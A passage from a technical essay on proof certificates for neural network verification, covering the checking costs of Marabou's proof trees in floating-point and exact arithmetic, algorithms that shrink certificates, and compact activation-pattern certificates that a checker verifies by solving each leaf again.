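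This repair works because the leaves are much easier than the whole query. In preliminary experiments for PICID, Isac and colleagues found that cvc5 could not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours. The 2022 paper therefore suggests using the fast verifier for most of the query and a slower, more precise solver for the few parts that cause numerical trouble. Later versions of Marabou follow this idea by testing each vector before storing it and marking the leaf for an external solver if the test fails.

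With this repair, the user has to trust cvc5's answer for those 77 leaves, and cvc5, an SMT solver, is a far larger program than the checker. The paper points out that an SMT solver that produces its own proofs could remove the need for this trust, because its proof could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

The checker may also have wrongly accepted some of the leaves that passed. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors too. A later checker avoids these errors by using exact arithmetic.

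### How long checking took

According to the paper, checking took less time than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average". This could mean that checking took 66.5% of the solving time, or that it took 66.5% less, which is 33.5% of the solving time. A bar chart compares the times for solving, recording and checking, but its bars are not labelled with values and the text gives no totals.

The lower ratio, 0.34, seems more likely because the introduction describes checking as "usually considerably faster" than solving. In the 2025 runs, the original method took 66 seconds on average to check a certificate and 266 seconds to solve a query, a ratio of 0.25. These runs are only indirect evidence, because the encoding had changed by then and the 266 seconds also cover SAT queries.

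On both readings, checking took less time than solving, whereas for Schur number five it took more. One reason is that a proof vector, like the hints in an LRAT proof, means the checker doesn't have to search.

### What the 5.7% leaves out

Isac and colleagues did not have time to add recording to all of Marabou's many components for tightening bounds, so they ran the experiments with the unsupported components switched off. Their baseline, which they call "vanilla Marabou", presumably lacked these components too. If so, the 5.7% overhead covers only the recording, and a user who switches from the full verifier also loses whatever speed the missing components provided.

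The two slowdowns multiply. For example, if the disabled components would have made Marabou twice as fast, a certified run takes 2 × 1.057 = 2.11 times as long as a run of the full verifier, an overhead of 111%. The factor of two is an illustration, since the paper does not measure the effect of switching the components off.

There is good reason to expect a substantial effect. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis that the full verifier runs by default at every new state of the search. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of neurons in earlier layers, which can show that a neuron has only one possible phase, so the verifier need not split on it. The full verifier also has a newer default search procedure that consistently outperformed the old one in the paper's tests. The verifier came second in the 2023 verification competition, but its proof mode works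 with only a subset of its features.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production*, a 2025 paper that shares several authors with the Marabou work, lists two ways in which certificates limit a verifier, the disabled optimisations and memory use. This confirms the direction of the effect, but the paper does not measure the slowdown. The restriction still applies in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a July tutorial by Isac (2026), which presents certificates as an optional setting that does not work with the parallel mode.

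Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between Marabou's proof mode and the full verifier on the same queries. The closest measurement is in the PICID paper, which compares the proof mode with NeuralSAT, the verifier behind Duong and colleagues' certificates. NeuralSAT uses the kind of symbolic methods that Marabou's proof mode lacks. With a limit of 90 minutes per query, the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries were as follows:

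| | Marabou with certificates | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 40 | 45 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 87 | 135 |
| Average time on UNSAT queries that all tested methods solved | 366 seconds | 49 seconds |

NeuralSAT was 7.5 times as fast as Marabou on the shared UNSAT queries. We cannot attribute the whole difference to the missing components, because the two programs differ in many other ways. But it suggests that the 5.7% overhead understates how much speed a user loses by requiring a detailed certificate.

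Based on the table, the 2022 averages also seem to leave out some of the harder queries. NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries and found 135 of them UNSAT. If these are the same queries as in 2022, as their number suggests, Marabou failed to solve 22 of the UNSAT queries at the time, so the overhead and checking figures exclude them. The figures also exclude recording time on SAT queries because they cover only UNSAT answers.

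The 2022 version of Marabou also did not record its preprocessing. In this stage, before the search starts, Marabou simplifies the query by tightening bounds, replacing ReLUs whose phase is certain with linear equations, merging equal variables and removing constant ones. An error there could change the query, and the certificate would then correctly prove the wrong statement. The omission also affects the measured overhead, because the running times with and without certificates both include preprocessing, but neither includes the time needed to certify it. PICID, which builds on Marabou, still does not certify this stage in its 2026 version.

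## Checking the same certificates in exact arithmetic

Marabou's C++ checker can make rounding errors, and nobody has proved its code correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. Imandra is a functional programming language, closely related to OCaml, with a built-in theorem prover, so the researchers could write the checker and prove it correct in the same language. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. On average, the new checker took between four and five times as long as Marabou took to solve the query, while the C++ checker took less than 1% of the solving time.

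### One leaf in exact arithmetic

The Imandra checker walks the same tree as the C++ one but computes the total at each leaf differently. To make the correctness proof easier, it represents the bounds as polynomials, as it does the equations. For example, y ≤ −1 becomes −1 − y ≥ 0. In the certificate checked by hand above, the weighted sum contained the term 2y. The Imandra checker would add 2 · (−1 − y), which cancels the 2y and leaves −2. After it does this for every variable, only a constant remains, and the leaf is UNSAT if that constant is negative.

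The checker can be exact even though the multipliers in the certificate are still Marabou's rounded numbers, because any vector whose exact total is negative is a valid proof. For example, the one-vector certificate (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) had a total of −1. If a rounding error changes its third entry to 0.001, the sum gains 0.001f₁ − 0.001b₃. The input bounds imply f₁ ≤ 1 and b₃ ≥ 0, so the total rises to at most −0.999 and the proof still holds.

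### Timings on 456 certificates

Desmartin and colleagues chose two benchmarks with many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly. One uses a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other uses a robot controller with 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou solved every query, producing 293 certificates for the first benchmark and 213 for the second. It found some other queries UNSAT during preprocessing and produced no certificates for them. Desmartin and colleagues then timed both checkers on the certificates smaller than 5 megabytes.

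| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 of 293 | 180 of 213 |
| Average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average checking time, C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average checking time, Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Imandra time ÷ C++ time | about 8,200 | about 890 |
| Imandra time ÷ solving time | 4.56 | 4.75 |

The comparison with the C++ checker is rough because the paper gives the C++ times to only one significant digit. A time of 0.003 seconds could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, so the first factor could be anything from about 7,000 to 9,900. The checking ratios in the last row are more precise. Getting the answer and checking it takes 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as getting the answer alone.

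Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so exact arithmetic did not change any verdict. The test gives little evidence about the C++ checker's reliability on harder queries, because it did not include the ACAS Xu networks, where Marabou had produced faulty leaves.

Because the checking ratios were similar, Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time is proportional to solving time regardless of network size, but they say this hypothesis needs further investigation.

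### The 5-megabyte limit and the missing lemmas

The size limit excluded 6% of the collision certificates and 15% of the robot certificates. Since the excluded certificates were the largest, the averages probably understate the checking time for the full set. The effect on the checking ratio is less clear, because the excluded queries probably also took longer to solve.

Five megabytes is also small for a detailed certificate. The collision network has roughly 275 equations, so the reference formula gives about 2,200 bytes per proof vector, and 5 megabytes hold about 2,300 vectors. By comparison, the ACAS Xu certificates of 2022 averaged about 12,900 leaves, each with a longer vector.

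Desmartin and colleagues also switched off the bound tightenings that Marabou derives from the ReLU function, which removed the lemma proofs. They have implemented lemma checking in Imandra but have not yet proved that part correct. They describe lemmas as key to solving larger queries, so Marabou was probably slower without them, which would make the checking ratio look better.

### Fractions that grow

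Desmartin and colleagues measured only total times. They suppose the gap between the checkers comes mainly from exact arithmetic and data structures chosen to make proofs easier, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

Exact arithmetic is slower because numbers get longer. A floating-point number always takes up 8 bytes, and a processor can add two of them with one instruction. Fractions behave differently:

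- 3/7 + 5/11 = 68/77
- 68/77 + 2/13 = 1038/1001

Two additions have turned one- and two-digit numbers into four-digit ones. In general, a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd), so each addition takes three multiplications. The program also has to look for common factors to keep the result short.

In this checker, however, the growth is limited. Each term of a leaf's total is the product of only three numbers (a multiplier, a coefficient and a bound), and the result at one leaf is not used at the next. If the certificate stores decimals, as the files for the 2023 version did, every denominator divides a power of ten, so adding many terms does not multiply the denominators together. For example, 0.37 × 1.21 × 2.3 = 1.02971 has five decimal places, as many as the three factors combined. Factors with 17 digits give products of about 51 digits, which fit into three 8-byte words. Operations on such numbers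 are much slower than floating-point operations, but their length alone probably does not explain a slowdown by a factor in the thousands.

### Lists full of zeros

The checker stores vectors as lists, in which each element leads only to the next. Lists are convenient for a correctness proof because Imandra comes with proven facts about them. But to reach the 400th element, the program has to step through the 399 before it, while an array gives direct access. Each ReLU split changes six entries in the lists of bounds, which the program reaches by stepping through the lists.

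The zeros in these lists probably add more time. In the paper's small example, a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output gives nine variables and five equations. Each variable has two bounds, so the system for a leaf has five equations and 18 bounds. Each of these 23 polynomials has ten coefficients, one for each variable plus a constant. The lists contain all 230 coefficients, although only 44 are nonzero.

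Turning bounds into polynomials makes this worse. Each ReLU neuron adds two equations and three variables, which have six bounds in total, so the system for a leaf is about four times as large as the equations alone. The 2023 version of the checker avoided this by reading the bounds directly from two lists while it computed the largest value of the weighted sum.

Desmartin and colleagues believe that other data structures, such as maps, could make the checker significantly faster because the vectors contain so many zeros. They tested this in their 2023 experiment but not in the 2025 one.

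### Four modes in the 2023 version

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* compares lists with sparse vectors, which store only the nonzero entries in a search tree. Both use the same exact fractions. The user can also choose whether the checker verifies the lemmas or simply accepts their bounds. The paper reports times in seconds for five ACAS Xu certificates:

| Network, property | C++, full check | Lists, lemmas accepted | Lists, full check | Sparse, lemmas accepted | Sparse, full check |
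|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| (2, 9), 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| (3, 7), 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| (5, 7), 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| (5, 9), 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

A full check with lists took about 150 times as long as in C++, but never more than 37 minutes. Lemmas accounted for about 80% of that time on every certificate, which fits the paper's observation that they make up most of a proof's size and checking time. The 2025 timings thus exclude the part of the check that had taken the most time.

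When the checker accepted the lemmas, sparse vectors made it 11 to 18 times faster on four of the five certificates. The number of zeros could explain this speedup. In that version's encoding, an ACAS Xu network starts with 305 equations in 610 variables, and its layer sizes imply that only about 7% of the 186,050 coefficients are nonzero. A program that keeps the zeros therefore processes about 14 times as many entries. The close match between this ratio and the speedup may be partly luck, since handling the search trees also takes time, but the arithmetic was the same in both modes, so the speedup must come from the data structure.

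Sparse vectors made a full check slower on all five certificates, by a factor of 1.1 to 39, and the longest run took 3.4 hours. The paper does not explain the slowdown. Its closing remark on the table reverses the two results, stating that sparse vectors are faster with lemma checks and slower without them.

Imandra's fastest mode, which used sparse vectors and accepted lemmas without verifying them, took two to three times as long as the C++ checker on four certificates and 20 times as long on the fifth. This comparison favours Imandra, because the C++ checker did verify the lemmas.

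The slowdown was about 150-fold in 2023 but roughly 890-fold and 8,200-fold in 2025, even though the checker had no lemmas to verify in 2025. One possible reason is the conversion of bounds into polynomials. Another is a fixed overhead per certificate, such as the time to read the file. The C++ checker needed several seconds for each ACAS Xu certificate but only hundredths or thousandths of a second for each 2025 certificate, so a fixed overhead would raise the later ratios much more. It would also help explain why Imandra took about as long on the collision certificates as on the robot certificates, although the C++ checker was ten times faster on the collision certificates. The published averages are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

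### Faster designs

As of late 2026, there appears to be no faster checker with a correctness proof for Marabou's proof trees, but related work suggests that one is possible. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a proof vector exactly need only grow in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. This theoretical result assumes that the checker skips zeros. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes rewriting the fractions in a standard form to keep the certificates compact.

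SAT solving offers evidence that a proved checker need not be slow. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents first wrote a simple LRAT checker in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and proved it correct. They then wrote a fast version in Rust and used the verification tool Verus to prove it correct against a matching specification. The fast version matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker on one thread and was faster on eight. It is fast partly because it renumbers the variables to keep its tables small. It also checks the steps of most proofs independently, so several threads can share the work. The leaves of a proof tree could be divided among threads in the same way, because checking each leaf requires only its own vector and the bounds along its branch.

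LRAT proofs contain no fractions, so these speeds do not apply directly to neural networks. However, the same project also includes proved checkers for certificates from the SMT solver z3, where some steps are Farkas arguments with exact fractions as multipliers. Exact checking is also possible outside a theorem prover, as when Isac and colleagues check PICID's certificates with a separate program, Carcara.

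*TorchLean* (2026) brings neural networks into the theorem prover Lean and checks a different kind of certificate there. These certificates justify the bounds that a verifier computes by passing intervals or linear functions through the network layer by layer. Support for the case-splitting search is still under development, so TorchLean cannot yet replace the Imandra checker for Marabou's proof trees.

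## Shrinking Marabou's certificates

Lemmas make up most of a Marabou certificate, and many of them are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which Isac and colleagues presented at the VMCAI conference in January 2026, describes three algorithms for removing the unnecessary ones. One algorithm reduced the average ACAS Xu certificate from 302,021 proof vectors to 52,890 and the average checking time from 66.4 seconds to 7.8.

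Storing fewer lemmas is the only way to shrink a certificate for a given tree, because every leaf needs its reason for UNSAT and all the vectors of a query have the same length.

### Tracing back from a contradiction

The first algorithm, *dependency analysis*, runs each time Marabou finds that a leaf is UNSAT:

1. It computes the weighted sum that belongs to the leaf's proof vector, as the checker will do later.
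2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, it looks up the origin of the upper bound. For each variable with a negative coefficient, it looks up the origin of the lower bound. A bound can come from the query, a case split or a lemma.
3. It marks every lemma it finds this way as part of the proof.
4. It repeats these steps with the proof vector of each marked lemma, until only bounds from the query and the splits remain.

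Any lemma left unmarked is unnecessary. SAT researchers use the same kind of backward pass, and Heule, Hunt and Wetzler combined it with proof checking in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*.

The three-neuron network from the first section shows how this works. Its certificate for the query y ≤ −1 has one leaf and two lemmas, f₂ ≤ 0 for the second neuron and b₃ ≤ 0 for the third. The leaf's vector gives the sum

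−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y.

The lower bounds of f₁, f₂ and f₃ and the upper bound of y all come from the query. Only the upper bound of b₃ comes from a lemma, so the algorithm marks that lemma and examines its proof vector, (0, 0, 0, −½, 0, 0, 0). This vector uses only the upper bound of y and the lower bound of f₂, which are both in the query, so the trace ends here. The other lemma gives an *upper* bound for f₂, which neither vector uses. Marabou can delete that lemma, which shrinks the certificate from three vectors to two.

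Each lemma has a number that shows when Marabou derived it, and the analysis of a lemma considers only earlier lemmas. Without this rule, the trace could loop. Suppose that lemma 5 relies on an upper bound for f₁, and that Marabou later uses lemma 5 to derive a tighter bound for f₁, lemma 9. If the algorithm looked up the tightest current bound, it would go from lemma 5 to lemma 9 and back again. The algorithm also flags each lemma it has analysed, so it analyses each one only once, even if thousands of leaves use it.

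### Using up the slack

Dependency analysis keeps every lemma that a proof vector uses, but the vector may not need all of them. In the example, the sum's largest value is −2, and any largest value below zero would give a contradiction. The second algorithm, *greedy minimization*, uses this slack to drop more lemmas.

Without the lemma b₃ ≤ 0, the checker would have to use the original upper bound of b₃, which is 1 in the paper's example. The largest value of the sum then changes as follows:

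| Term | With the lemma | Without the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| −f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0 | 1 |
| −2f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| −4f₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 2y | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −2 | −1 |

The total rises from −2 to −1 but stays below zero, so the same vector proves UNSAT without any lemmas. In the dense format of the first section, dependency analysis shrinks the certificate from 168 bytes to 112, and greedy minimization shrinks it to 56.

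If a vector uses several lemmas, the algorithm calculates each one's contribution to the total, which is the size of the variable's coefficient times the distance between the lemma's bound and the original bound. It then drops lemmas, starting with the smallest contribution, until the next contribution exceeds the remaining slack. Suppose the total is −1 and four lemmas contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Dropping the first three raises the total to −0.1. Dropping the fourth as well would raise it to 0.8, so the algorithm keeps that lemma.

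The vectors that prove lemmas can also have slack. If a lemma requires an input to be at most 0 and its vector proves that the input is at most −3, the slack is 3. The algorithm may use all of this slack. At a leaf, by contrast, the total must stay strictly below zero, although the condition printed in the paper also allows exactly zero.

The calculation takes little computation because it only sorts and adds numbers. Linear programming has a related idea, the *irreducible infeasible system*, a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any constraint were removed. Methods for finding such a system typically call a linear solver repeatedly. Isac and colleagues consider these methods a compelling direction for future work, but their own algorithms never solve another linear problem.

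They also never change the proof vector. The first section gave a different vector for the same query, (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which needs no lemmas. Greedy minimization reaches the same size by keeping the old vector and relaxing a bound, but in other cases a new vector might avoid lemmas that the old one needs. Some lemmas may also survive because the calculation always falls back on the original query's bound, even where a case split or an earlier lemma gives a tighter one.

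### Why the best choice for one vector can be wrong for the tree

For a single vector, no method can drop more lemmas than the greedy one. Each dropped lemma uses up part of a fixed amount of slack, so dropping the lemmas that use the least slack first drops the most lemmas. Isac and colleagues prove this by exchange. Suppose that some other selection dropped more lemmas. One could replace its lemmas one at a time with lemmas from the greedy selection that use no more slack, without exceeding the total. The result would contain the whole greedy selection plus at least one more lemma that fits within the slack, which the greedy method would have dropped as well.

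A certificate has many vectors, however, and they share lemmas. In the paper's example, one vector has a slack of 1 and uses two lemmas, with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. Another vector needs the first lemma. The greedy method drops the first lemma from the first vector's list, which leaves too little slack to drop the second, so both stay in the certificate. Dropping only the second lemma would have made the certificate smaller. The researchers therefore changed both minimization algorithms to skip lemmas that are already part of the proof and use the slack only on the others.

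The third algorithm, the *global* variant, first tries to drop the lemmas that depend, directly or indirectly, on the most other lemmas, using contributions only to break ties. It skips any lemma that does not fit into the slack and repeats the whole pass until it can drop nothing more.

Suppose a vector with a slack of 1 uses four lemmas. Lemma A contributes 0.9. Lemmas B, C and D contribute 0.3 each and depend on nothing.

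- If A depends on ten lemmas that nothing else uses, the greedy method drops B, C and D and keeps A with its ten dependencies, 11 lemmas in total. The global variant drops A and keeps only B, C and D.
- If A depends on just one other lemma, the greedy method keeps two lemmas and the global variant keeps three.

Neither order is always better, and neither guarantees the smallest certificate for the whole tree. Both algorithms have to decide at each leaf, before Marabou has explored the rest of the tree and determined which lemmas later leaves will use.

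### Deleting lemmas during the search

Marabou can delete unused lemmas during the search, unlike a SAT tool that trims a finished proof. Each lemma holds in only one part of the tree, so once the search has finished that part, no new leaf can use the lemma. If no leaf has used it by then, Marabou deletes it and frees its memory.

For an ACAS Xu network, each deleted lemma frees at most 4,840 bytes. Lemmas from deep in the tree can be deleted soon, because the search finishes small subtrees quickly. A lemma from the root has to stay until the search ends, even if it turns out to be useless.

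Isac and colleagues extend this idea in PICID. They write a lemma's proof to the file only after the analysis shows that the certificate needs it, and they use the same analysis to speed up the search.

### Results on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues compared the algorithms with Marabou's ordinary proof mode on six sets of queries:

- **ACAS Xu:** the usual 180 queries.
- **cersyve:** 12 queries on networks with 65 to 198 ReLU neurons that help to establish the safety of control systems.
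- **Cora:** 189 queries on a classifier for handwritten digits with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons. Each query covers one possible misclassification.
- **MaxLeaky:** 177 queries on a new network that classifies wines. It has 64 ReLU neurons and 48 neurons with two other piecewise-linear activation functions, Maxpool and LeakyReLU.
- **Robot navigation:** 2,340 queries on controllers with 32 ReLU neurons.
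- **SafeNLP:** 1,080 queries on two text classifiers with 128 ReLU neurons each, which test whether changes to words or sentences alter the result.

Each run used a single CPU. The limits were five hours and 16 gigabytes for ACAS Xu and Cora, and two and a half hours and 2 gigabytes for the rest. The table shows the averages without minimization and with the greedy algorithm:

| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
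|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| cersyve | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Cora | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

These averages cover only the queries that every method solved, and only the solving times include SAT queries. For cersyve, this leaves five certificates.

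Dependency analysis alone accounts for most of the reduction:

| Reduction in proof vectors | Dependency analysis | Greedy | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 80.4% | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| cersyve | 62.9% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Cora | 69.1% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| MaxLeaky | 23.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Robot navigation | 53.1% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| SafeNLP | 68.9% | 81.6% | 81.7% |

In the paper's table, dependency analysis achieves a reduction of at most a factor of 5.1, or 5.7 with greedy minimization, although the paper's conclusion gives the reduction as "by an order of magnitude" on several benchmarks. Both factors exceed the two to three common in SAT trimming. Despite its extra work, the global variant does no better than the greedy one on five benchmarks and clearly worse on Cora.

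The leaves limit how much further a better algorithm could shrink the certificates, but the paper does not report how many of the vectors belong to leaves. The ACAS Xu certificates of 2022 had about 12,900 leaves on average. If the newer certificates are similar, about 40,000 of the remaining 52,890 vectors still belong to lemmas.

### What minimization costs and saves in time

Greedy minimization changed the average solving time by between −2% (MaxLeaky) and +24% (Cora). The 7% to 20% in the paper's abstract is the range for the global variant, excluding MaxLeaky, where that variant was slightly faster than the baseline. The baseline already records certificates, so none of these percentages include the overhead of producing them.

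A change to Marabou's data structures hides part of the overhead. To isolate its effect, Isac and colleagues ran a version with the new data structures but without the analysis. This version was a little faster than the baseline on every benchmark except ACAS Xu. Solving with greedy minimization took 5% to 10% longer than with this version on five benchmarks, and 29% longer on Cora.

Over the 121 ACAS Xu queries, 82 of them UNSAT, the greedy algorithm added about 3,500 seconds of solving and saved about 4,800 seconds of checking, which reduced the total time by 3.6%. The benefit is much larger on Cora, where checking originally took longer than solving. Solving and checking a Cora query took 2,911 seconds on average before minimization and 1,849 with the greedy algorithm. Dependency analysis alone brought the average down further, to 1,719 seconds, because it did not slow the search.

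On four of the six benchmarks, checking time fell by a larger percentage than the number of vectors. Isac and colleagues suspect that the algorithms tend to keep sparse vectors, which have many zeros and take less time to check. For ACAS Xu, the new data structures seem to be enough to explain the difference. They alone reduced checking time from 66.4 to 46.6 seconds, with certificates of the same size. The remaining drop to 7.8 seconds was 83%, almost exactly the reduction in vectors. The results for cersyve fit the sparsity hypothesis better, since checking time fell by 81% and the number of vectors by only 69%. Small differences may not mean much, because the new data structures made checking 32% slower on SafeNLP, again with certificates of the same size.

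Nobody has yet measured how much time smaller certificates would save a checker with exact arithmetic. The savings could be large, since lemmas took up most of the Imandra checker's time in 2023. Isac and colleagues plan to measure the savings once that checker's correctness proof covers lemmas.

### Gigabytes and memory failures

The paper reports no file sizes, but at 4,840 bytes per vector, the average ACAS Xu certificate would take up 1.46 gigabytes before minimization and 0.26 gigabytes after. These are upper bounds for a binary file, because it need not store the zeros in the vectors.

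At 1.46 gigabytes, the average certificate would easily fit into the 16 gigabytes that each run had available. But the averages leave out the queries that ran out of memory, and without minimization this happened on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| ACAS Xu | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimization | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
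| Greedy | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| Global | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

About 3.3 million dense vectors, 11 times the average, would fill 16 gigabytes. The number at failure was probably different, because sparse vectors take less space and the verifier also stores other data.

Dependency analysis eliminated the memory failures, but Marabou still did not solve about half of the affected queries within the time limit. It solved 28 more queries than before, and 29 now timed out.

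Greedy and global minimization produced smaller certificates than dependency analysis on the queries that all methods solved, but they ran out of memory more often. The paper does not explain why. The extra data that these algorithms keep may contribute, but the published figures do not show how much memory it takes. Dependency analysis, the simplest of the three algorithms, was the best choice for a user who mainly wants answers on ACAS Xu.

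Even this algorithm found fewer UNSAT answers than the 113 that Isac and colleagues obtained on the ACAS Xu set in 2022. Different limits or changes to Marabou could explain the difference, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

On SafeNLP, with its 2-gigabyte limit, the greedy algorithm reduced memory failures from 272 to 208. Of the 64 queries that no longer ran out of memory, 23 returned UNSAT and 41 timed out. Cora had no memory failures, but greedy minimization still increased the number of UNSAT answers from 107 to 122. Isac and colleagues attribute this mainly to faster checking, which suggests that the five-hour limit included the check.

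MaxLeaky is the exception. Marabou solved 175 of the 177 queries without minimization, 172 with either dependency analysis or the global variant, and 174 with the greedy algorithm. Certificates shrank less here than elsewhere, and the extra information about each lemma takes memory. The version with only the new data structures ran out of memory on five queries, compared with one for the baseline. Greedy minimization reduced the five to three.

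### Proving a smaller network

Minimization leaves the proof tree unchanged, so every leaf still needs a vector, and the vectors are as long as before. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes reducing both the number of vectors and their length by proving the property for a smaller network. The work is still in progress, and the expected savings have not been measured. The next steps include an implementation and tests of certificate size, solving time and checking time.

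The smaller, *abstract* network has to allow every output that the original can produce, and it may allow others. If the abstract network cannot produce a bad output, neither can the original. The certificate therefore combines an ordinary Marabou certificate for the abstract network with a proof that the abstract network allows every output the original can produce.

The proposal builds the abstract network with CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that shares its name with the benchmark above. CORA looks for neurons in the same layer whose outputs have similar bounds, removes them, and adds an interval to the next layer to account for their effect. In the paper's example, a network has five hidden neurons, and for the allowed inputs three of them have the following bounds:

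| Removed neuron | Output | Weight to the next layer | Effect on the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.09 to 0.11 | −5 | −0.55 to −0.45 |

The abstract network keeps the other two neurons and adds a number between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. Because it does not record which number belongs to which input, it is simpler than the original but less precise.

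A checker needs the original query and the abstract network to check the second part of the certificate. It goes through the layers, confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones, and recomputes the intervals. It does not have to decide which neurons to merge. This part of the certificate should stay small because its size depends on the number of layers and neurons, not on the number of case splits. The checker could do these calculations in exact arithmetic.

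Marabou normally works with fixed numbers instead of intervals, and the paper gives two ways to encode an interval. One replaces the equation for a neuron with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The other adds an input variable that can take any value in the interval. The length of a proof vector depends on the number of rows, not the number of variables, so the second option should give shorter vectors, although the paper does not compare their lengths.

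If CORA could remove half of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, the reference formula gives 305 rows instead of 605, so each vector would be about half as long. A smaller network also has fewer neurons to split on. If this also halved the number of vectors, the certificate would be about a quarter of its original size.

The loss of precision can cancel these savings. The abstract network may produce a bad output that the original cannot, so the procedure checks each counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is false, the procedure refines the abstract network, which makes it larger again, and then repeats the verification. These runs do not record certificates, so any verifier can carry them out, and no recording time is lost on SAT answers. Only after an UNSAT answer does the procedure solve the final abstract query a second time, with Marabou in proof mode.

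## Activation pattern tree proofs: compact certificates that the checker must solve again

Even after minimization, a Marabou certificate stores a proof vector for nearly every leaf. A compact certificate omits these vectors. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) defines one such format, the *activation pattern tree proof* (APTP). The paper also presents a checker, APTPchecker, which uses Gurobi, a large commercial solver, to solve the leaves again.

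### What the verifier records

Marabou, NeuralSAT and most other leading verifiers search by case splits, a procedure also called *branch and bound*. The phases that the splits have fixed at a node of the search tree form an *activation pattern*. To produce an APTP certificate, the verifier only has to write down the pattern of each leaf.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The property is y₁ > y₂, so the bad output is y₁ ≤ y₂. The verifier cannot settle the whole query at once and splits on neuron 4. The inactive half is UNSAT. In the active half it splits on neuron 2, and again the inactive half is UNSAT. With both neurons active it splits on neuron 1, and both halves are UNSAT. The certificate lists four leaves:

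| Phases in the certificate | Full patterns covered |
|---|---|
| 4 inactive | 8 |
| 4 active, 2 inactive | 4 |
| 4 active, 2 active, 1 active | 2 |
| 4 active, 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 |

Four neurons have 16 possible combinations of phases, and the leaves cover each of them exactly once. Neuron 3 does not appear, because the verifier never had to split on it.

The file is plain text in a notation modelled on SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. It declares the variables, states the input bounds and the bad output, and then lists the leaves. The second leaf, for instance, is `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))`. The file omits the network's weights, because the verifier and the checker both read them from the network file.

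### A tenth of a megabyte instead of five

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report no file sizes, but a rough calculation shows the scale of the saving. Take a tree with 1,000 leaves, each about 10 splits deep, for an ACAS Xu network with 605 rows:

| Contents of the certificate | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dense proof vectors, no lemmas | 1,000 × 605 × 8 bytes | 4.84 MB |
| Phase lists as text | 1,000 × 10 × 13 characters | 0.13 MB |

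The phase lists are about 37 times smaller. Real Marabou certificates also contain lemmas, which widen the gap, while leaving out the zeros in the vectors would narrow it. Longer paths in the tree produce longer lists, but even a list for a leaf that fixes all 300 neurons is smaller than a dense vector, because each neuron takes two rows (16 bytes) in the vector and at most 13 characters in the list.

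The lists could be shorter still, because neighbouring leaves share most of their path and the format repeats it for each leaf. A binary file that goes through the tree once, with a two-byte entry for each of its 1,999 nodes, would need 4 kilobytes. The archive of cubes for the Pythagorean triples used the same method. There is little reason to do this for trees of this size, and people can read the text format.

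### Solving a leaf again

APTPchecker first confirms that the listed leaves form a proper tree, with both phases of a neuron below every split. Otherwise a certificate could omit the half of the query that contains the counterexample. The checker then builds a model of the network, the input bounds and the bad output. For each leaf, it adds the recorded phases and uses Gurobi to check whether any solution remains. It rejects the certificate if any leaf has a solution.

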